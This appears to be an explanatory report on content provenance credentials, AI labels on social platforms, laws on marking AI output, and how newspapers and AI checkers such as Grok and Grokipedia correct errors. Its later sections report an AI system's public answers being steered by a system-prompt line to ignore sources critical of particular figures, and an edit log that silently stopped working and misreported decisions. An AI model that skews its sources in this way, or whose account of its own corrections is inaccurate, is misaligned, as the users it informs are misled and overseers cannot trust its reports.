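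IPTC, which promotes Content Credentials to newsrooms, addresses the question of whether hackers can defeat them by saying that C2PA fixed problems in early versions, for example by requiring secure timestamps. This doesn't answer the researchers' objection that someone can replace the timestamp. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, note that since version 2.3 the programme has set security levels for signing certificates. These levels should help readers' tools distinguish a secure camera from an insecure one, but they don't fix a validator that ignores revocation.

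### When a credential and a watermark disagree

Even without a stolen key, a valid record can mislead by leaving something out. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with AI, watermarked them, and signed them in two versions. One version's record disclosed that AI had made the image, while the other's described only an edit in a photo program. Both records were cryptographically valid because C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to disclose that an image came from AI.

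The researchers uploaded one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify site. With the honest record, the site identified the image as AI-generated. With the other record, it displayed the image as human-edited, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. The site couldn't read the watermark, which would have revealed the omission.

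The researchers propose checking both signals and flagging any conflict. This check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including ones they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The test conditions made a perfect score easier to achieve, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, used one very robust watermark, and didn't test attempts to remove it. Still, the experiment shows that tools could catch this kind of omission with fairly little effort.

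When signals conflict, though, the checker can't tell from the conflict alone which one to believe. Young and colleagues describe how someone could discredit a genuine photo by making a trivial edit with an AI tool. The tool correctly records the use of AI, and a poorly designed display then labels the whole photo AI-generated. A photo of police violence could lose its credibility because AI had retouched a corner of the sky. A display that showed the original and marked the edited area would let readers see how little had changed. Otherwise, somebody has to track down the original or its photographer.

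### Signed publishers and signed quotations

Fake news reports often borrow a real broadcaster's name. A signed publisher identity helps because a forger who copies the broadcaster's logo still can't sign with its key. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs the video of its daily news programme. IPTC maintains a Verified News Publishers List, which validators can use to confirm that a named publisher signed an item. Publishers apply by completing a questionnaire about their company and news output, and the certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year. Many small papers can afford this, although integrating the signing tools into a newsroom's systems usually costs more.

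IPTC does not judge the quality or truth of what publishers on the list produce. A signed story is therefore evidence of who is responsible for it. If the Washington Post had signed "Jimmy's World" in 1980, a validator would have correctly shown that the Post published it and that nobody had altered a word.

Quotations, a frequent source of complaints in the newspaper audits, would benefit from a similar record. A newspaper that signs an article proves which words it printed, which would expose a doctored copy but wouldn't show that a senator quoted in the article said the words attributed to them.

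For readers to trace a quotation to the speaker, the newspaper would have to publish a signed recording and link the quotation to the right moment in it. C2PA's standard already covers audio files, and IPTC reports that work to extend it to plain text and web pages is mostly finished. Microsoft's early prototype for authenticating news also included transcripts. With the recording, a reader could hear the words and judge whether the reporter had cut an important qualification. Somebody could still play a cloned voice into the recorder, just as somebody could photograph a screen.

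The senator's office could also sign a transcript, which would make it hard to deny the words later, but it would probably sign only what it was happy to have quoted.

Quotations are also short, and people copy them without the rest of the article. A hash of the whole article can't confirm a single sentence copied from it. Watermarks won't solve this, because detectors work poorly on short passages and paraphrasing can defeat them. A watermark for AI-written text, such as the one Anthropic has introduced, also wouldn't show whether the speaker said the words.

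### What an editor learns by asking

An editor who receives the flood photo by email can ask the sender where they were standing, what happened just before, who else was there and whether there are more pictures. The editor can check whether the answers agree and ring a shop on the same street. These questions have a decent chance of exposing a staged scene or a false caption, both of which would pass every cryptographic check.

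A sender can lie convincingly about when they took a photo, and few editors can spot a skilful edit by eye. A secure record of the capture time would be better evidence than the sender's word. It would also help an honest bystander unknown to editors. A validator can check the record in seconds for any number of people.

A signature on a document has much the same uses and limits. In the invented paving story, suppose the county's payment system had signed the spreadsheet when the woman exported it, which is technically possible because C2PA supports common Office formats. The reporter could have confirmed at once that the file came from the county and that the woman hadn't changed the figures, but the paper would still have missed the refund.

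A signed record of origin might also identify a source who wants to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. Removing the C2PA credentials from the footage would protect her better, but it would also remove the evidence of where the footage came from.

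Checking a file can also create privacy risks. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compares Golaszewski and colleagues' findings with research on surveillance. Web-based validators receive the whole file, the user's internet address and the exact time of the check. Even some tools that check the file on the user's own computer contact a server every minute during a session, which can reveal when an investigator is working on the file. The signed records may also contain enough detail about editing tools and steps to link several images to one device.

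IPTC quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, formerly of the photo agency Getty Images, on this conflict: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He proposes that the source prove their identity privately to a trusted intermediary, such as a news organisation, which then signs the material publicly. Readers could check the signature, but they would still rely on an editor who knows the source's name and has promised not to print it.

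## Whether origin records reach readers, and what readers can infer from them

A record made inside a camera helps readers only if it is still in the file when they open it, and it seldom is. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a page that tracks how many images on the web carry such a record, reports that a crawl on 1 July 2026 found records in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The count was also 15 in mid-June, and 4 and 5 in the two earlier runs, but a rise of ten images is too small to call a trend.

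Few of the 15 look like press photographs. OpenAI had signed six, and the software companies Adobe and Canva had signed five between them. IPTC had signed the other four, which were on its own website. No camera maker had signed any. IPTC's list of signers fits a complaint made a year earlier in PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), which said that "basically no photos published online" carried the data and blamed the industry for concentrating on marking AI images instead of signing real ones.

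### Where the record gets lost

Most people who photographed the flooded street would have used a phone that can't sign pictures. Even if the phone could, an editing app without C2PA support might save a copy with no record, or with one that no longer matches the picture. A newspaper that follows IPTC's current advice deletes the camera's record and attaches its own. The newspaper's web servers may then compress the picture so that it loads faster, which breaks the hash. That had probably happened to one of IPTC's 15 images. Another had an expired certificate, so only 13 passed the checks.

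Social networks often strip the origin record when they process an upload. They can also read the record without showing it to readers. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, which investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

These losses multiply. Even if each of four steps preserved the record 80% of the time, a big improvement, only 41% of signed photos would reach readers with it intact.

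### Indicator's audits of platform labels

Indicator has tested the last part of this journey twice. It used AI-generated material, whose records are supposed to trigger an "AI" label on social networks. In October 2025 it reported on 516 posts on five platforms, which had labelled 169 of them, about a third. For the follow-up in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The last column below comes from IPTC, which analysed the results:

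| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Google's output, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's output, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all of OpenAI's output, missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's output |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some of Meta's output |

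LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's output out of three, which probably explains why both scored 67%. Meta's tool notes that an image is synthetic in an older kind of metadata, which LinkedIn doesn't read. Pinterest reads both kinds, but it can't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google writes. Instagram apparently reads only the older kind, although its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee. (TikTok joined the committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).)

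Companies could fix these mismatches fairly quickly. But the audit's results are close to a best case, because it used well-known tools whose makers have promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark.

### What a missing credential shows

Since most genuine photos arrive without a camera's signature, a reader needs to know how much suspicion its absence justifies. That depends on how much more often fakes lack a signature than genuine photos do. Let g be the share of genuine photos that reach the reader with a valid camera signature, and f the share of fakes that do. Then

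factor = P(no signature | fake) / P(no signature | genuine) = (1 − f) / (1 − g)

A reader multiplies the odds that the photo is fake by this factor. Suppose that one photo in ten of a certain event is fake, so the odds are 1 to 9 before the reader looks for a signature, and that no fakes carry one (f = 0):

| Genuine photos that arrive signed (g) | Factor | Chance that an unsigned photo is fake |
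|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 10.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 52.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 91.7% |

If 1% of genuine photos reach readers with a signature, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing one. IPTC's crawl suggests that the true share is even lower. If the share were 90%, a missing signature would make a photo that had seemed probably genuine slightly more likely to be fake than genuine.

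The calculation uses photos that are still signed when they reach readers, so better cameras alone won't change it much. If cameras signed 90% of genuine photos but only one record in 20 reached readers, g would be 4.5% and the factor about 1.05.

A signature that reaches readers can be strong evidence that a photo is genuine, even when few photos have one. If 1% of genuine photos and 0.01% of fakes carried a valid camera signature, finding one would multiply the odds that the photo is genuine by 100. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point without the numbers, and recommends starting with material where authenticity matters most, such as election information and court evidence. The benefit depends on very few fakes carrying valid signatures, which is why the security flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues found matter so much.

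The same reasoning applies to a missing AI label. In Indicator's audit, Instagram left 90 of 105 synthetic images unlabelled. If Instagram never mistakenly labels real photos, a missing label multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by 90/105, or 0.86, which would lower a 10% chance to 8.7%. A missing label on LinkedIn is stronger evidence that an image is real, because it multiplies those odds by about a third, but this holds only for images from tools like those in the audit.

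### People who can't sign or don't want to

Suppose the industry succeeds and 90% of genuine photos arrive signed. If 100 of 1,000 photos are fake and 900 are genuine, 90 of the genuine ones have no signature. A reader who rejects everything unsigned avoids all 100 fakes but also rejects those 90 genuine photos, which make up 47% of the unsigned ones.

The people who took those 90 photos are unlikely to be a random sample. Many will have older or cheaper phones, and some will have removed the record to protect themselves. The factor of 10 is wrong for these groups. If only 5% of anonymous sources in a repressive country send signed footage, a missing signature on such footage justifies a factor of about 1.05, however common signing is elsewhere. An editor who has spoken to the source can make this adjustment, but a reader who knows nothing about the source can't.

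Signing can be a serious risk for such people. In WITNESS's scenario of the anonymous filmmaker, which Masnick quotes, the software adds her account details to every exported file by default, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. WITNESS also warns that a government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specifications. Even without names, someone who collected an activist photographer's records over several months could map where the photographer had been.

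Widespread signing would also make real footage harder to dismiss as fake if it is signed, and easier if it is not. Say a bystander films a police officer hitting a man, and the officer's lawyer claims the video is AI-generated because it has no signature. That argument is very weak today, because hardly any genuine video is signed. If most genuine video were signed, the argument would sound much stronger, even though the bystander's phone might just be too old to sign video. If the bystander had a newer phone and could produce a signed original, the lawyer would have to explain the signature.

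AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that fabricated material will attract more scrutiny as signing becomes normal. Genuine unsigned material will attract it too, because a missing record doesn't distinguish the two. Young and colleagues call for research on displays and public education so that people don't discredit authentic media that lacks a record. They also advise showing the public mainly high-confidence results, which would reduce mistakes about weak records but leave more genuine photos with no result displayed.

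### How labels change belief

Readers don't do these calculations, and experiments suggest that they treat a label as a hint about whether the claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made images, and each set contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with either a label on a human-made image or no label on an AI image.

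The researchers had hoped that labels might make people think harder about every post. Instead, compared with the group that saw no labels, people who saw them judged posts as follows:

| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More often correct (84.9% with a label, 82.1% without) |
| True claim, AI image | Less often correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Less often correct |
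| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference |

AI labels made people doubt true claims that had AI illustrations and believe false claims that had ordinary photos. The second effect is more worrying for news, because an old photo with a false caption is a common form of misinformation and would correctly carry no AI label. This effect resembles the implied truth effect, in which people who see warnings on some false posts assume that posts without a warning have passed a check.

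To measure the overall effect, the researchers used d′, a score for how well people tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that people believe false claims as often as true ones. The score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false" would therefore get about 59% of claims right without labels and 58% with them. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the evidence that labels make people worse judges overall is much weaker than the evidence that they shift errors from one kind of post to another.

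Participants also knew that their task was to spot false claims, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't trying to do. The researchers had to write the true captions for AI images themselves because they found too few real examples.

About 76% of people who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. But people were also suspicious of the labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67% thought they had noticed an unlabelled AI image.

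Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels on headlines reduced trust even in headlines that were true or written by people, but did not increase trust in unlabelled ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews this research and reports that labels saying only that AI made something reduce belief in misleading posts but do little to discourage engagement with them. Labels that warn of possible harm are better at discouraging sharing. The review also describes an experiment by Li and Lu with AI-generated news images. Readers responded better when the news organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money, though they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

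Most of this evidence concerns AI labels, so it bears only indirectly on records that authenticate real photos. The closest study, by Feng and colleagues (also cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues), tested indicators modelled on C2PA. Participants confused the credibility of the indicator with the credibility of the media. The same mistake could mislead readers when a genuine photo has a false caption, because the photo's valid record could make the caption more convincing.

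There is still a good case for certifying real material. Participants in the 24-post experiment rejected true claims more readily than they accepted false ones, and a meta-analysis of 67 papers found the same tendency. A record that helps people believe true reports would address the more common error. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when C2PA data supports it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

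Laws in the EU and California now require companies to mark AI-generated content. Neither yet requires anyone to sign a genuine photograph.

In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form that identifies it as AI-generated or manipulated. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that day, and on 2 December 2026 for older ones (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted this summer, gave older systems the four extra months.

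Since 2 August, Article 50(4) has required organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, to disclose this where people can see it. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* confirms that the Omnibus left this duty unchanged. The duty doesn't cover a private person who posts a deepfake for non-professional reasons. A publisher also need not label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, so an accountable editor can legally replace a label.

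Content in circulation before 2 August does not need to be marked retroactively, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the European Commission recommends marking it where feasible. The Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. The duties themselves are binding, and FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

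California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio these systems make, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for detecting content their systems made. The Act doesn't cover text. Many other American states have narrower laws, often about deepfakes in election campaigns.

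An amendment that California passed in 2025 goes further, but its main duties haven't taken effect. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance records that follow a recognised standard, tell users that they exist, and avoid knowingly stripping them where this is technically feasible. This addresses the losses Indicator measured. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must have them embed a record of the device and the time of capture by default, though users can turn this off. Devices from before 2028 are exempt, and people will keep taking unsigned photos with them for years.

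## Corrections: admitting an error and reaching the people it misled

A label or a signed record can help readers only while they are looking at the file. Someone who read the invented paving story the day it ran and then went on holiday would come home still believing the county had paid twice for one road. Only a correction that reached that person could change the belief.

A full correction involves five tasks, which in the paving story might have gone like this:

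1. Learning of the error. The treasurer called the paper about the bank statement.
2. Deciding that it is an error. The editor checked that the refund came before the story.
3. Admitting it publicly. The paper printed a correction under its own name.
4. Reaching the people who saw the original. The correction ran in the same paper, so subscribers at least had a chance to see it.
5. Fixing the permanent record. The paper attached the correction to the archived story, where a researcher or an AI system might find it years later.

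Correcting your own error is different from rebutting someone else's. A fact-checker who rates a senator's claim false admits no error, and the senator can keep repeating the claim. A newspaper that corrects itself withdraws its own claim, despite some embarrassment. AI checkers and Community Notes mostly rebut other people's claims, and they could do that very well without ever correcting a mistake of their own.

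### Maier's study of ten newspapers

Maier followed up his accuracy audit by looking for corrections in ten of the newspapers. Sources had reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and Slate reported that no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

The newspapers often didn't know about the errors. Only 130 of the sources, about one in ten, said they had told the newspaper. Maier explains in Nieman Reports that some of the others thought the error too small to matter or doubted that a correction would help, and some feared reprisals. But telling the newspaper made little difference. Four of the 130 sources got a correction (3.1%), compared with 19 of the other 1,090 (1.7%). If all 1,220 had complained and 3.1% had got a correction, the newspapers would have published about 38 corrections instead of 23, so better complaint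 forms alone would have achieved little.

The study relied on the sources to judge what was an error, and the papers may have had good reasons to reject some complaints. But even if only 46% of these 130 complaints were justified, which is the share San Jose's reporters accepted, the papers corrected four out of about 60, or under 7%. Some sources may not have wanted a correction. Slate says they asked for one, but Maier writes only that they informed the paper, and someone who mentions a wrong age to a reporter may not expect one.

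In 2009, the Washington Post's ombudsman discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some dating from 2004. Yet in surveys that Maier cites, most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

Newspapers that made it easier to complain published more corrections. The New York Times averaged one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was advertising a phone number and an email address for complaints, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. Neither organisation is likely to have become that much less accurate, so a long list of corrections is poor evidence of bad reporting.

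### What corrections did for readers

Corrections were rare but could work very well on the people who saw them. In one experiment, 2,862 Americans saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. The real broadcaster had retracted a story about this man. Some participants then saw the broadcaster's retraction, while others saw an outsider question the story's source. Of those who saw neither, 63.3% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw only the outsider's criticism and 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction.

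This comparison favours the retraction, because the broadcaster admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only raised doubts. The comparison also involved a single story from a broadcaster that most Americans don't follow. Still, readers have good reason to trust an admission more than an accusation, since a publisher has little motive to invent its own mistakes.

The retraction lowered trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. This loss is small next to the gain in accuracy, but a publisher that keeps quiet may avoid it. Readers say they want corrections, and the European Journalism Observatory cites studies in which American readers saw them as a way for newspapers to regain credibility. But these general opinions may not predict how people react to a particular correction.

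Rebutting other people's claims can also reduce trust. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants. Political fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the news. Trust fell most when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their politics.

Publishers can avoid admitting a mistake by editing the story without saying so. Maier's article describes news organisations that "scrub" their errors online, sometimes by removing a whole story without explanation. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2014), the guest host pointed out that readers of a corrected story may see only that the publisher has updated it. A silent edit helps later readers, but it leaves earlier readers misled and removes evidence that might have alerted them to the error.

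Newswatch reports that nearly all the printed corrections in Maier's study also appeared in the newspapers' electronic archives. But the papers corrected few of their errors, and the other 98% of flawed stories went into the archives uncorrected. Poynter (2007) warned that people would later find such errors in databases and repeat them. AI checkers now search much of the same material.

### What X users got when they asked Grok

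Wack and Warren provide the best comparison so far of an AI checker, Grok, with a public system for rebutting false posts, Community Notes. They took a random tenth of the replies on X that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026, which gave them 47,899 requests. After excluding requests about deleted posts and about replies, which Community Notes seldom covers, they compared the remaining 36,675 requests, which concerned 29,294 posts, with all the notes X had released by 1 October.

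| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers recovered for 83% of requests | 15.6% of posts had a note, 3.3% displayed one |
| Median time after a request | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours, for posts that displayed a note |
| Where the result appears | Under the user's question | Under the original post |
| Can it publicly confirm a true post? | Yes | No |

The other 84.4% of posts had no note of any kind, even after seven months. Contributors favoured popular posts, and posts with a displayed note accounted for 5.3% of all likes. Only 55 of these 968 posts had a displayed note before the first user asked Grok.

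Grok was far faster and answered many more questions. But its answers often reach few people because they appear in the replies, whereas a displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post. Grok has also become less available since the study, because X now limits its answers to paying subscribers when demand is high.

The 51.4% of posts that Grok judged true is a share of the 19,042 on which it gave a true or false verdict. If the mixed verdicts and refusals are included, it called 40.0% of posts true and 37.9% false. Many people who ask whether something is true are apparently doubting an accurate post. (Some were not really asking. An AI model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, but leaving these out raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%.)

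Community Notes can't help those people. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and raters marked them "Helpful" more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings versus 50.0%). X displayed none of them, because its code excludes every note that confirms a post. X stopped assigning statuses to such notes in March 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It has since resumed assigning statuses and says it plans to let these notes qualify for display.

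These figures describe Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. Two people checked a sample of the answers, but only for whether the researchers' AI model had correctly classified them as "true" or "false". When Wack and Warren adjusted the result using a Perplexity model's judgements and counted each request separately, the share of true posts was 50.2%, plus or minus about four points. This makes it less likely that Grok was simply agreeing with everyone, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

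Grok and Community Notes sometimes contradicted each other. X displayed notes on 152 of the posts that Grok had judged true. An AI model classified 57.3% of those notes as saying that the post's central claim was false, so in those cases either the note or Grok was wrong. Readers could seldom tell which from Grok's answer alone, since only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source.

### When the AI checker is wrong

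Even if only 5% of Grok's "true" and "false" verdicts were wrong, this sample would contain about 1,200 errors, and it covers only a tenth of two months' requests. Correcting them would require the same five tasks as correcting a newspaper story.

An error is harder to discover when the answer is private. The treasurer could complain about the paving story because the newspaper had published it. If a chatbot had told 300 residents one at a time that the county paid twice, the treasurer might never have found out, and the residents would have had no reason to doubt it. Even in Maier's study, sources reported only a tenth of the errors they knew about.

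Grok's answers on X are public, so outsiders can find them. Wack and Warren recorded both a true and a false verdict from Grok for 233 posts in their sample. Mistakes in classifying the answers could account for many of these conflicts. Where Grok did change its verdict, anyone who had seen only the first answer would need to go back and read the later ones to learn of the change.

Public answers don't guarantee a quick correction either. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a complaint from five American secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states. They said that Grok had repeated false election information for ten days before the company corrected it, and that posts sharing it on other social networks had reached millions of people. The company then had Grok direct people to the official website Vote.gov. The change helped people who asked later, but it didn't reach those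 who had already seen a screenshot of the false answer.

X already notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post if a Community Note later appears on it and stays up for 24 hours. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026), Musk announced in July that X would also send them a direct message. Innovation Village reports that Meta sends similar alerts. Newspapers could never notify someone who had bought a single copy at a newsstand.

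The alerts could also cover Grok's mistakes, because a Grok answer on X is a post that contributors could write a note on. But notes on replies are extremely rare. Of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, only one displayed a note.

Updating an AI model can prevent future errors, but it doesn't tell the people who received wrong answers. An AI company could still argue that updates are a way of correcting errors. An update that removes a common type of mistake may improve millions of future answers, which is a real advantage over a newspaper's correction, which repairs one story. But an update may change an answer without anyone at the company knowing that the old one was wrong. As with a silent edit, the people who received the old answer don't hear about the change. The next update may also bring the mistake back.

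The same is true when an answer changes because the system has found a new web page. People who asked a chatbot about the fake Ryanair image before Full Fact published its articles would have had to ask again to get the right answer.

Companies can make some changes visible by publishing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt that told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An engineer at xAI, which makes Grok, acknowledged the change, blamed an employee and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Users would have had much more trouble finding the error from Grok's answers alone.

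### Grokipedia's edit log

The closest thing to a public corrections column for an AI system is probably the edit log of Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Grok writes the articles. Readers can propose changes and cite sources, and Grok accepts or rejects each change. Each article has a public list of proposals and decisions.

For a while, Grok decided the median proposal in about three minutes and accepted 76.5% of factual updates, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). This record is far better than the newspapers' four corrections for 130 complaints. But it doesn't show that Grok decided correctly, and a system that accepts most proposals will also accept some bad ones.

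Anyone who wants a correction to Grokipedia has to get Grok to accept it. After Savage wrote a blog post about errors in an article, a volunteer who had already proposed more than 100 edits to the site asked Grok to read the post, confirm that Savage was right and make the changes (Savage 2026, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*). Grok could also review its own proposals. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok suggested an addition to the article on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and then rejected it. Newspaper editors also judge complaints about their own work, but a complainant can go to a different editor.

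Decisions on readers' proposed changes stopped around 24 April 2026. The company did not announce this, and readers kept sending in proposals. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions in the following three months, while 13,002 proposals waited "in review". One of the requested changes was to note that SpaceX had gone public in June.

The log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite of the articles in March, it listed many accepted edits as rejected, apparently because the software could no longer find the passages they referred to. Grok had approved ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales in the site's first week. The log later showed nine of them as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes. DiResta and Robertson could detect the discrepancy only because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had kept a copy of the earlier log.

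Other AI systems cite Grokipedia. One analysis in March found about 356,000 citations of it in AI answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is a small fraction of Wikipedia's 25 million, but an error still waiting in Grokipedia's correction queue can mislead people who have never visited the site.

### What the companies promise

Companies' written policies on correcting AI answers mostly concern privacy. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lets people request a correction or removal if ChatGPT gives false information about them. OpenAI says it will consider each request based on the law and what its models can technically do. The treasurer could use this procedure if ChatGPT falsely accused him of fraud, but a resident who got a wrong answer about the price of the road could not.

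Someone who asks OpenAI to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers has to prove their identity, link to the conversations and supply evidence. OpenAI states in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", whereas a newspaper editor could call a bank, for example, to check a claim. If OpenAI grants the request, it stops the information from appearing in future answers. This may be the right remedy for someone whose address has leaked, but it does nothing for people who have already read a false accusation.

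Removing a false statement can be easier than replacing it with a true one. Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct a false detail about a person, but offered to block information in response to prompts such as the person's name.

xAI made a similar promise in its May 2026 privacy policy, which ConductAtlas' *Correction of inaccurate output on request* quotes. The company would make "reasonable efforts" to correct false personal information, but warned that this might not be feasible. The company is now called SpaceXSI, and in October it told users in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* not to rely on output as the truth and that it didn't guarantee to correct defects. These terms don't cover Grok on X, which comes under X's own terms. Users of Grok's app and website can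 flag an answer as inaccurate, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. That helps the company learn of an error but commits it to nothing further.

### A public correction log for an AI checker

A log that covered all five tasks would need more than a list of mistakes. Suppose a chatbot relied on the paving story to tell residents that the county had paid twice. Its entry might look like this:

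| Task | What the log records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Who reported the error, and when | County treasurer, 6 May |
| Deciding | Who decided, when, and on what evidence | A named reviewer, 7 May, from the bank statement and the paper's correction |
| Admitting | The claim, the old and new verdicts, the cause, the model version and the dates affected | "County paid twice": changed from true to false. The system relied on a story that left out a refund. 4 to 7 May |
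| Reaching | How many answers were wrong, and how many recipients the company told | 300 answers, 240 people told |
| Fixing the record | Changes to public answers and stored verdicts, and a history of the entry | 12 public replies marked, stored verdict replaced |

Newspapers' own corrections often lacked some of these details. In a study of 600 corrections from 70 papers, Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson found that only 30% said when the error had happened and very few explained how, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007).

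The log should also list complaints that the company rejected, with its reasons and without private details. Otherwise a company that turned down 126 of 130 complaints would appear to have made four mistakes. Outsiders should keep copies, as the Tow Center did with Grokipedia's. If the company also published a hash of the whole log each day, anyone with an old copy could show if it later altered an entry.

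No company could log every wrong answer, but a reasonable rule would be to log any wrong verdict that the system had posted publicly or given to more than, say, 100 people. Someone still has to notice these errors, and X's experience suggests that requests from users can help. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) found that experienced contributors wrote notes sooner when X showed them that many users had asked for one. But the requests went mainly to posts that were already popular, so a wrong answer about a county road might never attract enough of them.

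Privacy is a harder problem. To find the 300 residents, the company would have to search private conversations for a particular claim, and many users would object to that even for a good purpose. The company could ask permission in advance and alert only those who agreed. A public log can also spread the falsehood it corrects. Someone whom a chatbot had wrongly called a criminal would probably not want their name permanently listed next to the accusation, so the log would have to omit the name and the company would have to contact the recipients directly.

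Grok's replies on X would be the easiest place to start. They are public, and X has a record of which account asked each question, so it could post the correction under the original answer and notify the person who asked.

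## Reputation and legal liability: what a verifier loses by being wrong

X would have to spend money and accept some embarrassment to notify everyone who saw a wrong Grok answer, and it can decide not to. A newspaper that refuses to correct a damaging error risks losing readers or losing a lawsuit. These risks encourage accuracy, but they deter only certain kinds of error, and courts have just begun to work out how far AI companies are liable.

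### When checking pays

A publisher that cared only about money would check a claim when

c < Δp × d × L

Here c is the cost of the check, Δp is how much the check lowers the chance of publishing an error, d is the chance that somebody catches a published error, and L is what the publisher loses if the error is caught.

Suppose another day on the paving story would cost the paper $200 and lower the chance of a serious error from 10% to 4%. The firm would almost certainly notice a false accusation but might not act on it, so say d is 50%. If a caught error costs $20,000 in legal fees and cancelled subscriptions, the extra day is worth 0.06 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $600. That is more than the $200 it costs, so the paper should do it.

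If the possible error is a wrong age in a profile, with d at 10% and L at $50, the same improvement in accuracy is worth 30 cents, less than the cost of a phone call. This fits what the Canadian journalists told researchers, that they left vague assertions unchecked unless the assertions were defamatory.

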